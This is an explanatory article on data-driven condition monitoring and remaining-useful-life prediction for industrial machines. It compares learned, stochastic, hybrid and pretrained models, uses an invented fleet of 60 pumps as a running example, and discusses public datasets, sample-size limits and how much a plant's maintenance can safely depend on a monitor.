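# Relying on data-driven models to monitor industrial machines without a physical model

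## What a data-driven monitor does and how it predicts failure

Pumps, motors, turbines and other industrial machines wear out, and most show some sign of it before they fail. A bearing vibrates more than it used to, or a casing runs hot. Condition monitoring uses sensors to detect these signs while the machine runs, so that someone can intervene before it breaks.

One way to interpret the readings is with a physical model, a set of equations that people who understand the machine write to describe its behaviour or wear. A data-driven monitor instead uses a model that has learned from past records what healthy running looks like, or how readings change as failure approaches, to judge a machine's condition from its sensor data. A hybrid model is a learned model that also contains some physical knowledge, such as a wear equation. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *A comprehensive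 review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, report that most research on predicting failures now concerns data-driven models. They attribute this to convenience, because an engineer can build one without expert knowledge of the system and use the same technique on different kinds of machine. The main drawback of leaving out the physics is the amount of data the builder needs.

### Detection, diagnosis and prognosis

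A monitor can do up to three jobs. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Diagnosis is identifying the fault, such as a crack in a bearing's inner ring rather than damage to one of its balls. Prognosis is predicting when the machine will fail.

In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) call detection the fundamental objective in bearing monitoring, since a diagnosis is of little use if the monitor cannot reliably tell a faulty bearing from a sound one. Detection can use the evidence an existing fault leaves in the readings, but prognosis concerns a future failure, which depends partly on how hard the plant will run the machine. In *Standardizing Research Methods for Prognostics*, Uckun, Goebel and Lucas therefore treat uncertainty as an inherent part of the prediction. The uncertainty is wide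 while a component is fairly new and usually narrows as damage builds up and failure approaches.

Prognosis usually estimates the remaining useful life (RUL), the operating time left before a machine can no longer do its job. RUL is best measured in units that reflect what wears the machine out, which may not be units of time. Uckun and colleagues therefore count an airliner's life in take-offs, a car's in miles and a printer's in pages.

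Predicting remaining useful life (RUL) requires assuming that components age with use, time and environment, and that damage accumulates and does not repair itself. It also requires assuming that signs of damage appear before the machine stops working, and that they track the component's ageing well enough to yield an estimate. The assumption that signs appear early is the most doubtful, because some components fail with hardly any warning, and no model can extrapolate a trend that the sensors never detected.

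A plant's maintenance policy determines how it uses the monitor's output. Corrective maintenance means repairing a fault after it occurs. Preventive maintenance follows a fixed schedule. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires certain life-limited aircraft parts to be replaced after a set number of cycles. A fixed schedule means replacing some parts that would have lasted longer and missing others that wear out early. Salinas-Camus and colleagues point out that the schedule can also become invalid when the machine's actual use differs from what its designers assumed. Predictive maintenance schedules work using a forecast for the individual machine, but someone still has to decide when to stop the machine. *PRONOSTIA*, by Nectoux, Gouriveau and colleagues, describes a monitoring system as seven layers, from sensors to the operator's display, with prognosis as the fifth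 layer and decision support after it.

### An invented fleet of pumps

A hypothetical plant has 60 pump positions, each fitted with a new pump on the same day. The plant logs vibration at each position every hour for five years, about 2.6 million readings in total. In that time, 12 pumps run to failure, and the maintenance crew replaces another 30 that still work. A new pump takes the place of each of these 42, so the plant uses 102 pumps in all, 60 of which are still running when the five years end.

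The plant therefore has plenty of data but very few recorded failures. It has 12 run-to-failure records, each the sensor history of one pump from the start of service to failure. The other 90 histories are censored records, which end before the pump fails, so its failure time is unknown. Of these, 30 end at an early replacement and 60 at the end of the log.

These numbers also show why Uckun and colleagues call the mean time between failures a "rather crude estimator" of when a component may fail. The fleet has run for 300 pump-years with 12 failures, so the mean is 25 years, even though no pump has been observed for more than five years.

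### A detector, step by step

A detector can work without any failure records. It learns what normal readings look like, measures how far each new reading is from normal, and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a limit.

Suppose each pump has one vibration sensor at the bearing near the motor and another at the far bearing. The monitor's builder first picks a period when the pump was healthy, perhaps the first weeks after installation, and calculates each sensor's mean and standard deviation over that period. The builder then converts every reading to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that sensor's healthy mean.

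The builder next applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of readings varies most. Suppose the two sensors have a correlation of 0.9 when the pump is healthy, because both readings rise when it works harder and fall when it idles. PCA then finds one direction along which the readings move together, with a variance of 1.9, and another along which they move apart, with a variance of only 0.1. The builder keeps the high-variance direction as a description of normal behaviour and treats whatever lies outside it as residual.

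The monitor computes two distances for each reading. Hotelling's T² is the sum of t²/λ over the kept directions, where t is the reading's position along a direction and λ is the healthy variance there. It is large when the pump's readings vary in a familiar pattern but by an unusual amount. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared length of the residual, and it is large when the sensors no longer relate to each other in the usual way.

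Readings from two mornings at the pump show the difference. On the first, both sensors read 2 standard deviations above normal. T² is 4.2 and SPE is zero, and the pump may simply be working hard. On the second, the near bearing reads 1.5 standard deviations above normal and the far bearing 1.5 below. Neither reading would cause concern on its own, but SPE is 4.5, compared with a healthy average of 0.1, because two readings that normally move together have moved in opposite directions.

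The last step is to compare each distance with its alarm limit, the value above which the monitor raises an alarm. This limit is hard to choose when the readings are not Gaussian. If the sensors are related nonlinearly, an autoencoder can replace PCA. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress the readings through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct them, and its reconstruction error serves as the distance.

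An alarm from such a detector means only that the readings are unusual. A loose sensor can trigger one, and so can a change in operating conditions (load, speed, temperature, duty and the like) that alters the readings while the machine's health stays the same. The detector also depends on its builder's judgement about which hours were healthy. If a pump arrived with a bad bearing and the builder labelled its first hours healthy, readings that reflect the bad bearing will count as normal.

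### A remaining-life predictor, step by step

A remaining useful life (RUL) predictor needs data from machines that have failed, because it learns from examples where the remaining life is already known. Ramasso and Saxena note in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* that the true remaining life at any point in a complete run-to-failure record is the failure time minus the time at that point.

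The builder of a monitor might have hourly readings from 12 failed pumps, one of which ran for 20,000 hours. The builder cuts that pump's record into one-week windows of 168 readings, starting a new window every 24 hours, which yields 827 overlapping windows. Each window's label is the number of hours between its end and the failure, so the first window gets 19,832, the second 19,808, and the last 8. After doing the same for the other 11 pumps, the builder fits a regression, which means adjusting a function f until f(window) is as close as possible to the label, usually by minimizing the average squared error. In service, the function takes the last week of readings from a working pump and estimates how many hours remain before it fails.

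Vibration from a pump with 19,000 hours left probably looks the same as vibration from one with 15,000 left, so a regression trained to separate such early windows will learn noise. Many modellers therefore cap the remaining-life label at a constant, so that it counts down only over the last part of the machine's life.

The window count can also overstate how much failure data there is. A dozen pumps may produce ten thousand labelled windows, but those windows describe only twelve failures, and if all twelve were bearing failures, the training data contain no examples of a leaking seal. The 90 censored pumps contribute no labels. If the crew removed a working pump after 14,000 hours, it would have lasted longer, but how much longer is unknown. Counting its removal as a failure would train the model to predict failures too soon, so plain regression leaves the pump out, while survival-analysis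 methods can use the fact that it lasted at least 14,000 hours.

The builder can also predict failure less directly, by compressing the readings into a health indicator, a single number meant to track the machine's wear. The builder then projects that number forward to the level at which the machine fails, which requires modeling how wear changes over time.

### Three families of prognostic model

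Salinas-Camus and colleagues sort data-driven prognostic models into machine learning, stochastic models and Bayesian filters. In practice, the difference between them is how much the builder has to assume about wear before looking at any data.

Machine-learning models assume the least about its shape. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a window one time step at a time and carries a memory forward, with learned gates that control how much of it to keep. A convolutional network slides small learned filters along the window to detect local patterns such as a burst of vibration. Either can serve as the f in the regression above. Both still depend on having enough run-to-failure records to train on, and on future failures resembling those records. The output is normally a single number, with no margin of error unless the builder adds one. In the review's sample of papers, LSTMs are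 the most used models, followed by particle filters and convolutional networks. That ranking is only a rough guide, because the sample takes machine-learning papers from 2018 onwards and papers on the other families from a wider span of years.

Stochastic models treat wear as a random process. In a Wiener process, the health indicator drifts upward at an average rate μ, with random Gaussian steps of size σ added, and the machine fails when the indicator first reaches a limit. At distance d from that limit, the remaining life has mean d/μ and variance dσ²/μ³. Suppose a pump's indicator stands at 4, failure comes at 10, the drift is 0.02 a day and σ is 0.1. The expected remaining life is 300 days, with a standard deviation of 87. Once the indicator reaches 9, the expected life is 50 days and the standard deviation is 35, a narrowing that Uckun and colleagues describe. A formula gives the whole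 distribution, and a builder can fit μ and σ to rather little data, but the model assumes a steady average drift. It also lets the indicator move downward, which suits a noisy indicator better than real damage.

A hidden Markov model represents the machine's condition as a few states, such as healthy, degraded and critical, instead of a drift. Sensors do not measure the state directly, but each state produces readings with its own probability distribution. At each time step, the machine stays in its current state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The standard version assumes that the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the machine has been in it, which is doubtful for wear. Hidden semi-Markov models relax this assumption.

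Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings Using Vibration Signals*, combined a detector with a model of this kind. They used three bearings of the same type from a public set of laboratory tests. All three ran at the same speed and load and failed from a defect in the outer ring, after 123, 161 and 158 minutes. The team treated the first 20 minutes as healthy and used PCA to merge two vibration features into one health indicator, whereas the detector above uses PCA differently. One feature is the strength of vibration around the frequency at which an outer-ring defect should repeat. Because that frequency is calculated from the bearing's geometry, the model is, strictly speaking, a hybrid. The alarm limit was the healthy mean plus three standard deviations. Once the indicator passed that limit, a clustering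 algorithm split the rest of each bearing's life into a degraded and a critical state.

The researchers trained the model on the two longer-lived bearings, then estimated the third one's RUL every ten minutes. The estimates were well off in the degraded state but became more accurate over roughly the last 40 minutes. Ksoulos and colleagues call the early errors conservative, but they attribute them to this bearing wearing faster than the training pair, which would ordinarily lead a model to overestimate remaining life. The model also classified the test bearing as degraded from about minute 10, within the 20-minute period that the team considered safely healthy for the other two. With only one test bearing, nobody can tell whether the model detected damage early or raised a false alarm.

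Bayesian filters keep a running estimate of one machine's condition and correct it whenever a reading arrives. A particle filter holds many guesses about the current damage, perhaps a thousand. It moves each guess forward with an equation for how damage grows, compares the reading that each guess implies with the actual one, gives more weight to the guesses that match, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. Projecting the guesses forward until they cross the failure limit gives a range of estimates for that machine's remaining life. The Kalman filter also updates an estimate with each reading, but it uses closed-form formulas, and its basic form assumes linear change and Gaussian noise. A filter is data-driven if its growth equation comes from a model fitted to past records, and hybrid if the equation comes from physics. Salinas-Camus and colleagues credit these filters with needing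 no run-to-failure data, which is true of the updating, but the growth equation and the failure limit must still come from another source.

### The public datasets

Researchers seldom have even twelve failures of their own to work with. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (2021) explains that failures are rare in safety-critical systems, that heavy preventive maintenance makes them rarer, and that manufacturers and operators hesitate to publish data on the ones they have. Much of the field's evidence therefore comes from a few public datasets, each artificial in a different way.

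C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) is NASA's computer model of a large turbofan engine, and the datasets generated with it are known by the same name. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) describes four subsets. Each row is a snapshot from one operating cycle, with three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. The training data follow each engine until it fails. The test data stop some time before failure, and the task is to predict how many cycles each engine had left.

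| Subset | Operating conditions | Fault modes | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 (compressor) | 100 | 100 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 (compressor) | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 (compressor, fan) | 100 | 100 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 (compressor, fan) | 248 | 249 |

Ramasso and Saxena give the FD004 counts the other way round, 249 for training and 248 for testing.

The engines in C-MAPSS are simulated. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues explain in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* that they imposed an exponential loss of flow and efficiency on parts of the engine, with a random starting level and rate, until a health index reached zero. A model that does well on C-MAPSS has therefore learned a wear curve that people wrote. The 2021 paper adds that the flights amount to six snapshots of standard cruise, and that when a fault begins does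 not depend on how the engine has flown, so a model can learn from the data how a fault grows but not when it will start. The replacement for C-MAPSS, N-CMAPSS, feeds recorded flights into the simulator and ties the onset of faults to past use, though the engines are still simulated. In the C-MAPSS training sets, every engine runs until it fails, so all 100 FD001 records are complete, compared with 12 of 102 for the pumps.

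PRONOSTIA is a test rig in Besançon, France, that wears out real ball bearings. Nectoux and colleagues released data from 17 of them for a 2012 competition, with six complete records for training and eleven truncated ones for testing. The bearings ran under three combinations of speed and load, from 1,800 rpm at 4,000 newtons to 1,500 rpm at 5,000. They started undamaged, so the wear is genuine, and a worn bearing typically shows several kinds of damage at once. But the wear is artificially fast, because the rig presses on each bearing so hard that it lasts only one to seven hours. Two of the three loads exceed the bearing's maximum dynamic load, which the paper lists as 4,000 newtons. Some bearings failed suddenly, without the slow rise that an RUL predictor is designed to detect. The standard formula for bearing life also did not match the observed lives.

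The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) bearing data come from a two-horsepower electric motor. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*, the experimenters used electrical sparks to cut pits 0.007 to 0.040 inches across into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of the test bearings. They then put each bearing back in the motor and recorded its vibration at loads of 0 to 3 horsepower. Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data* contains only four recordings of healthy bearings, one per load. Vieira and colleagues point out that all four come from a single configuration, with one bearing at each end of the motor, while each combination of fault type and size is a different bearing. *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) cautions that the dataset was not made for training and testing machine-learning algorithms, and that careless use can produce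 nearly meaningless scores. The dataset is also narrower in scope than the other two, because the pits are there from the start of each recording and the experimenters did not run the bearings to failure. The data can therefore train a model to detect or diagnose faults, but not to predict remaining life.

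## Deciding whether to do without a physical model

A plant that has recorded few failures can partly compensate with engineers' knowledge of how its machines wear. That knowledge takes effort to write down and can be wrong. A detector can often work without it because healthy readings are plentiful, so the decision whether to use it matters most for predicting remaining useful life (RUL).

### The case for each approach

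Physical models take a lot of work to build. Salinas-Camus and colleagues note that they are hard to validate, depend on assumptions about operating conditions, and need heavy computing when the equations are strongly nonlinear. Most cover only one component. In a pump set, wear in the bearings, seals, impeller, coupling or motor can change the load on the other parts. A physical model of the whole set would need equations for each part and for how they interact, whereas a data-driven model can take all the sensor readings at once.

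In *Data-Driven RUL Prediction Using Performance Metrics*, Diaz-Gonzalez, Coursey and colleagues (2024) argue for leaving physics out because expert knowledge may be impractical to obtain for complex systems. Their method for aircraft engines learns only from records of how earlier engines lost performance. They concede that physical models are powerful when data are limited, and that data-driven methods explain little.

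The case for physical models is strongest when a machine will run under conditions that its past data don't cover. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, describe these models as accurate, robust and interpretable, but requiring complete knowledge of one particular system. Data-driven models extrapolate poorly and can make physically implausible predictions. If a plant has always run its pumps at 1,500 rpm and now wants to run them at 1,800, an equation that includes speed gives a wear rate at 1,800 rpm, and an engineer can check whether its assumptions still hold at that speed. A network trained only on data from 1,500 rpm will also give a wear rate, but none of its training examples show whether that rate is right at 1,800.

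Braun and colleagues list "generalizable" as a strength of data-driven approaches and poor generalization as a weakness. Both can be true because the same technique is easy to transfer from pumps to gearboxes, but a model trained on one set of pumps may fail on pumps that work differently.

Hybrid models aim to combine the accuracy of physics with the flexibility of learning. Builders can use physics to generate training data, such as simulated failures. They can also design the model so that it cannot produce certain physically impossible outputs, or discourage those outputs with a penalty during training. For the pumps, a builder might simulate extra run-to-failure records, design a network whose wear estimate can only rise, or penalize the network during training whenever the estimate falls.

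*Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) objects that hybrids still require substantial physical knowledge and modelling expertise, which may limit their use in industry. One answer is to use only knowledge that applies to almost any machine. In *Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning*, Bajarunas, Baptista and colleagues (2024) built a hybrid that assumes damage does not reverse and separates the causes of wear from its effects on sensor readings. Even such general rules have exceptions. For example, batteries appear to recover some capacity when they rest.

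Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues also penalize any recovery in performance, yet they call their method entirely data-driven. Whether a model counts as purely data-driven or hybrid therefore depends partly on what researchers choose to call it.

### How many failures a model needs

Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, calculate how much a shortage of failures limits a model's accuracy. They count each run-to-failure record as one sample, however many readings it contains, so the 827 windows from a single pump's record count as one sample. Averaging the model's squared error over a machine's whole life gives one number per machine, and these numbers are independent if the machines are.

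The other main quantity is the model's complexity, p, which measures how many different patterns the model can fit. (The technical name is pseudo-dimension.) A linear model with 21 sensors has p = 22, while a deep network may have hundreds or thousands. Suppose there are n records and the builder caps remaining life at B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average squared error on the whole fleet then differs from its error on the training records by at most

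B² × √[(2p log(2en/p) + 2 log(4/δ)) / n],

where e is Euler's number. The bound depends mainly on p/n, the ratio of complexity to failures. When the wear signal is strong compared with the noise, the squared error due to having too few records shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to p/n itself. Le and Nguyen prove that no learning method can improve on that rate in general.

For planning, they estimate the root-mean-square error more simply, as about 0.126 × B × √(p/n), so halving the error takes four times as many failures. The 0.126 comes from a single published result for an LSTM trained on the 100 engines of FD001, for which they set p = 320.

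For the invented pumps, with remaining life capped at 2,000 hours, the rule gives an error of about 1,300 hours for an LSTM of the same complexity and 12 failures. That is useless, because a constant prediction of 1,000 hours would never be off by more than 1,000 hours.

If the physics is correct, the model can be much simpler. The builder assumes a shape for the wear curve, such as a power of time, and uses the readings to estimate how far along the curve a machine is. The model then has to learn only a linear correction. With one unknown in the wear curve, p falls to the number of sensors plus two, which is 23 for the turbofans and 4 for a pump with two sensors. Le and Nguyen calculate that this cuts the number of failures needed by 93% compared with an LSTM, 96% compared with a convolutional network and 99% compared with a transformer (a larger kind of network). For the pumps, the rule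 now gives an error of about 145 hours from the same 12 failures.

Most of this saving comes from using a simpler model. A plain linear model of the turbofans has p = 22 without any physics, so by this count adding physics to it saves nothing. Physics helps by giving the builder a reason to expect such a simple model to fit.

Stochastic models are another way to keep things simple. In *Rethinking RUL Prediction*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou cite a hidden semi-Markov model trained on only eight degradation histories. They trained a similar model on data from one sensor across 64 FD001 engines, and its error was 34.5 cycles, compared with 33.7 for an LSTM that used nine sensors.

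Le and Nguyen's numbers are rough. They ran no new wear tests and checked their predictions only against published benchmarks for turbofans, batteries and bearings. Predicted and observed values differ by a factor of 2.5 on average, and by a factor of 5 for the main error bound. For the six PRONOSTIA training bearings, the rule gives an error of 14,663 seconds, while published methods typically achieve about 3,000. The LSTM result on FD001 doesn't independently test the rule, because Le and Nguyen used it to set the constant. The complexity values are also estimates, and a transformer has p = 3,200 in one of their tables and 640 in another. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting a single model's error.

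Collecting more records also doesn't remove the differences between machines. If pumps of the same type last for very different lengths of time, a model that treats them all alike will always have an error of at least about the standard deviation of their lifetimes divided by √3. For one set of batteries, this minimum error is 214 cycles. A published model reduced the error to about 91 cycles by using measurements from early in each battery's life to adapt to that battery.

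### When the assumed physics is wrong

Assuming the wrong wear curve causes an error that data from more failures cannot remove. Suppose pump wear follows the cube of time, slow at first and fast near the end, but the model's builder assumes that it is steady. The resulting error is about 28% of the average life, according to Le and Nguyen's figures, or about 5,500 hours for pumps that last 20,000 hours on average. Assuming an exponential curve, which can take a similar shape to the cubic, reduces the error to about 630 hours.

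With fewer than about 20 records, a simple model with the wrong curve can outperform a complex model that could represent the right one, because the complex model has too little data. Le and Nguyen advise fitting several wear curves and estimating how poorly each one fits, for instance by leaving out one machine at a time and predicting it from the rest. The builder then picks the curve with the smallest sum of two errors, the error from its poor fit and the error from limited data. With 12 pumps this takes little computing, although 12 failures may not be enough to tell two similar curves apart.

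### What an early replacement is worth

Le and Nguyen also estimate how much information a censored record contains compared with a complete one, which depends on when in its life the machine wears. If wear follows the cube of time, its rate is proportional to the square of time. The information in a reading grows with the square of that rate, or the fourth power of time. Summed over the readings, a record that covers only the first fraction c of the machine's life therefore contains c⁵ of the information in the full record.

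If the crew replaced each of the 30 working pumps halfway through its life, each record would be worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, of a complete one. All 30 would add about one complete record to the 12 the plant already has.

That figure measures how well the records show a pump's current wear. Le and Nguyen give c⁷ for predicting when the pump will fail, because small errors in the curve grow as the model projects it forward. By that measure, the 30 replacements are worth only about a quarter of a complete record. If the crew had waited until 80% of each pump's life, the same 30 would be worth about ten complete records for estimating wear and six for predicting failure.

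Stopping a record early loses less information under other wear patterns. With steady wear, a record that stops halfway through the machine's life keeps half its value for estimating wear. If wear is fastest at the start, the first 60% of life can hold 96% of the information about wear, although Le and Nguyen warn that such early readings are much less useful for predicting the time of failure.

These formulas are hard to apply to a real plant. They require the fraction of its life that each machine had used, which nobody knows for a pump that never failed. They also assume that the crew's reasons for replacing a pump had nothing to do with its health, so the calculation doesn't hold if the crew picked the noisiest pumps.

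### Pure and hybrid models on the same data

Direct comparisons mostly favour hybrid models. In 2022, Arias Chao and colleagues combined a physical model of engine performance with a neural network. Such hybrids can predict failure substantially earlier than purely data-driven models, and need less training data for similar accuracy, according to *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026).

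Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies and found that hybrid models consistently predict better than conventional baselines. However, lithium-ion batteries and bearings dominate the sample, and most solutions are tailored to a single problem. They also found too little evidence for some other benefits that researchers claim for hybrids, and they call for benchmarks that compare different ways of adding physics.

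In the benchmark results that Le and Nguyen collected, physics seems to help most when failures are scarce. On FD001, with 100 training engines, physics-informed models have errors of about 13 to 14 cycles, no better than the best other methods, which have errors of 12 to 14. On PRONOSTIA, with six training bearings, physics-based features reduce the error from over 3,000 seconds to under 1,500. These figures come from separate publications, which may differ in how the data were prepared and scored.

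Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a more controlled comparison in *PEFT-MuTS*. They trained several models on the same small samples of turbofan and bearing data, with five runs each. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network trained only on these samples. MKDPINN is, judging by its name, a physics-informed network. PEFT-MuTS is their own model, which they first trained on unrelated data. The table gives average percentage errors, calculated with a slightly different formula for the bearings.

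| Training data | ResNet-18 | MKDPINN | PEFT-MuTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD002 engines, 0.7% of samples | 51.5 | 45.1 | 38.4 |
| FD002 engines, 14.4% | 31.4 | 27.3 | 26.4 |
| FD004 engines, 0.7% | 34.9 | 30.9 | 26.6 |
| FD004 engines, 7.2% | 27.4 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| Bearings, condition A, 5% | 26.1 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Bearings, condition A, 10% | 22.8 | 12.8 | 18.2 |
| Bearings, condition B, 1% | 44.2 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
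| Bearings, condition C, 1% | 13.5 | 9.2 | 8.8 |

MKDPINN, the physics-informed model, beats ResNet-18 in every row, but physics may not be the reason. MKDPINN also uses meta-learning, training meant to help a model adapt from few examples, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Another purely data-driven network did slightly better than MKDPINN on condition B, with an error of 21.2%.

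Bajarunas and colleagues tested their general-knowledge hybrid on turbofans and batteries. It produced better health indicators than a model that measures deviation from healthy behaviour, and did about as well as a model trained on the true state of health. This is useful because the hybrid doesn't need measurements of the true state of health, which a plant can rarely get without taking the machine apart.

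### Borrowing from unrelated data

Pretrained time-series models are meant to compensate for the shortage of failure data without adding a physical model. A network first learns general patterns, such as trends and cycles, from a large collection of time series from other sources. The builder then applies the network to the machine's data, either with its weights frozen or after some further training.

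Fu and colleagues pretrained their model on 371,055 segments of brain activity from sleeping people. They then froze it and trained a small add-on, with 0.5% as many parameters, on data from the engines or bearings. The resulting model had the lowest error of the three in all but one row of the table. The engine samples contain few readings but draw on about 30% of the engines, so they do not represent a plant with only a handful of failures. The bearing tests are closer to that situation, with one bearing per operating condition for training and four for testing.

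Pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement. When Fu and colleagues kept the design but skipped pretraining, the error on the smallest FD004 sample rose from 26.6% to 28.1%. Removing the part that combines the sensors raised it to 36.3%. Pretraining mattered more on the bearings in condition A, where skipping it raised the error from 19.7% to 28.5%.

Another encouraging result comes from field data. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) fed sensor readings from two types of Nokia device into Chronos-2, a forecasting model they did not retrain, and trained a small network on its internal outputs to estimate remaining useful life. The average error was 44 days for the first device type, compared with 88 for the best alternative, and 64 days for the second, compared with 95. However, they had 297,345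 labelled samples for the first device type and left tests with few labels to future work. They also split the data only by date, so the same device could appear in both the training and test data.

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) found that MOMENT, a general pretrained model, detected abnormal cases less well than small models fitted to healthy data from the target machines. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On FD001 engines, where the task was to flag the last 30 cycles before failure, a small autoencoder scored 0.957 and MOMENT 0.731. On recordings of pump sounds, the best small model scored 0.694 and MOMENT 0.550. MOMENT also took about 45 times as long per reading on the same graphics card. Wen and Chen kept MOMENT frozen;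 fine-tuning it might have narrowed the gap in scores.

Training data may explain part of this. *FreqCondNorm* (2026) points out that general models such as MOMENT were not trained on high-frequency industrial vibration, where many bearing faults show up.

Newer models forecast industrial readings reasonably well. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 187 tasks from nine sources. Google's TimesFM-3 did best overall, with an average error 29% below that of a simple forecast that repeats the last cycle. The reduction ranged from 65% on a metro train's air compressor to 8% on offshore drilling, and other models did better on some sources. Forecasting the next readings is also easier than predicting a failure that may be months away.

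Haugland and colleagues then trained a smaller model on simulated data. Adding simulated networks of springs, chosen to imitate the smooth oscillations in certain oil wells, improved forecasts for those wells. Forecasts on general tasks became much worse until the team mixed the two kinds of simulation equally. Choosing the springs required some idea of how wells behave, so the training data included a little physical knowledge even though the springs do not represent any actual well.

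### Why attribution tools do not replace a physical explanation

When a physical model predicts early failure, an engineer can trace the prediction to a cause, such as a high load. Builders of neural networks often use attribution tools, which instead estimate how much each input contributed to an output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) averages each sensor's effect on the output over all combinations of the other sensors.

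*Rethinking RUL Prediction* describes serious weaknesses in both LIME and SHAP, two tools for explaining a model's predictions. LIME can give drastically different explanations for the same input. SHAP has to approximate its values because 21 sensors already have about two million combinations, and the approximations can differ substantially from the exact values. The two tools also often rank the sensors differently, so the engineer has to decide which ranking to believe.

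Even exact, stable SHAP values would not explain the machine. For example, two models might predict a pump's remaining life from two vibration sensors whose readings normally rise together. The first model starts at 100 days and subtracts 10 for each unit on the near sensor. The second also starts at 100 but subtracts 5 for each unit on either sensor. When both sensors read 2, both models predict 80 days. With a healthy reading of zero as the baseline, SHAP assigns the whole 20-day loss to the near sensor in the first model and splits it equally between the sensors in the second. Both results describe their models correctly, but neither shows whether the bearing is cracked or the shaft is out of line, or what would happen at a higher speed.

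Attribution can still help a builder find mistakes, such as a model that relies on a sensor with no plausible link to wear. A hidden Markov model may be better for explaining the damage itself, because engineers can sometimes match its states to physical stages. In composite materials, researchers have matched the states to cracking, separation of the layers and fibre breakage.

### Which approach suits which plant

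A plant can usually detect faults without a physical model if its records of healthy operation cover the conditions in which the machine will run. Some physical knowledge is easy enough to include anyway, such as the frequency at which the signal from a bearing defect should repeat.

A purely data-driven predictor of remaining useful life makes sense when the plant has records of many failures of the kind being predicted, from machines that worked under similar conditions. Le and Nguyen suggest using simple or physics-constrained models when there are fewer than about 50 run-to-failure records, and deep networks only for large datasets. A pretrained model is worth trying alongside a small one if the builder tests both on machines whose data was not used to train either.

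A hybrid suits a plant with few failures whose engineers know roughly how the machine wears but not how fast. If they are unsure of the shape of the wear curve, they are safer assuming only that damage does not reverse. A full physical model is better for a new design with no failure history, or for a machine used well outside past experience, if the wear mechanism is well understood. If failures are few and nobody understands the wear, the plant has no good basis for an RUL prediction and should settle for detection.

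The hypothetical plant could therefore run a data-driven detector on all 60 pump positions. If most of its 12 failures were due to worn bearings, it could also fit a simple wear curve to predict bearing life, but it would still have no basis for predicting how long a seal will last.

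## Deciding how much may depend on the monitor

Whether a monitor is good enough depends on what people do, or stop doing, because of it. A vibration detector on the 60 pumps is worth having even if it misses some failures, as long as the crew keeps inspecting the pumps as before. If the plant cancels inspections because it has the detector, the missed failures matter much more.

### Four ways to use the same monitor

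A plant can depend on a monitor to different degrees. The table starts with the use that carries the least risk.

| Use | If the monitor misses a failing pump | If it flags a healthy pump |
|---|---|---|
| Extra advice, with the schedule unchanged | The next scheduled inspection may still find the fault | Someone makes an unnecessary check |
| Choosing which pump to inspect first | The failing pump waits behind others | A healthy pump takes a place in the queue |
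| Lengthening an inspection interval | The fault has longer to grow before anyone looks | An extra inspection uses up part of the saving |
| Replacing an inspection or a fixed life limit | The pump runs until it fails or another safeguard stops it | The crew strips or replaces a sound pump |

Using the monitor to choose the order of inspections can leave some pumps unchecked, even if the crew does as much work as before. Suppose the crew can inspect five pumps a month, enough to cover all 60 in a year. If it always picks the five with the highest vibration scores, it may never inspect a pump whose fault doesn't affect vibration. Reserving two of the five places for pumps taken in rotation would guarantee each pump an inspection at least every 30 months.

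Lengthening the inspection interval from three months to twelve raises the average wait between the start of a fault and the next inspection from six weeks to six months. It also leaves fewer chances to find faults that the monitor may miss. Someone examining a bearing will probably also notice a leaking seal, which the vibration sensors may not detect.

A fixed life limit, such as replacing a part after 15,000 hours, doesn't depend on detecting anything, so it can protect against wear that gives no warning. A monitor cannot replace that protection. Maintenance credit is permission to change or drop scheduled work because a monitor is in use, such as by lengthening an interval or dropping a check or life limit. Either change calls for proof of how many failures the monitor detects, which is hard to get from a dozen failures.

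### How many alarms are real

The invented fleet of 60 pumps has 2.4 failures a year. Suppose its monitor detects 95% of them in time and wrongly flags 1% of healthy pump-months, where a pump-month is one pump running for one month. The fleet runs for 720 pump-months a year, nearly all of them healthy, so the crew gets about 7.2 false alarms a year. It also gets about 2.3 true alarms (0.95 × 2.4), so only about one alarm in four is real.

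Better detection would hardly change that, because only a quarter of the alarms would be real even if the monitor detected every failure. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% of healthy pump-months would make three in four real. The unit used for the false-alarm rate also matters, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of hourly readings would produce more than 5,000 false alarms a year.

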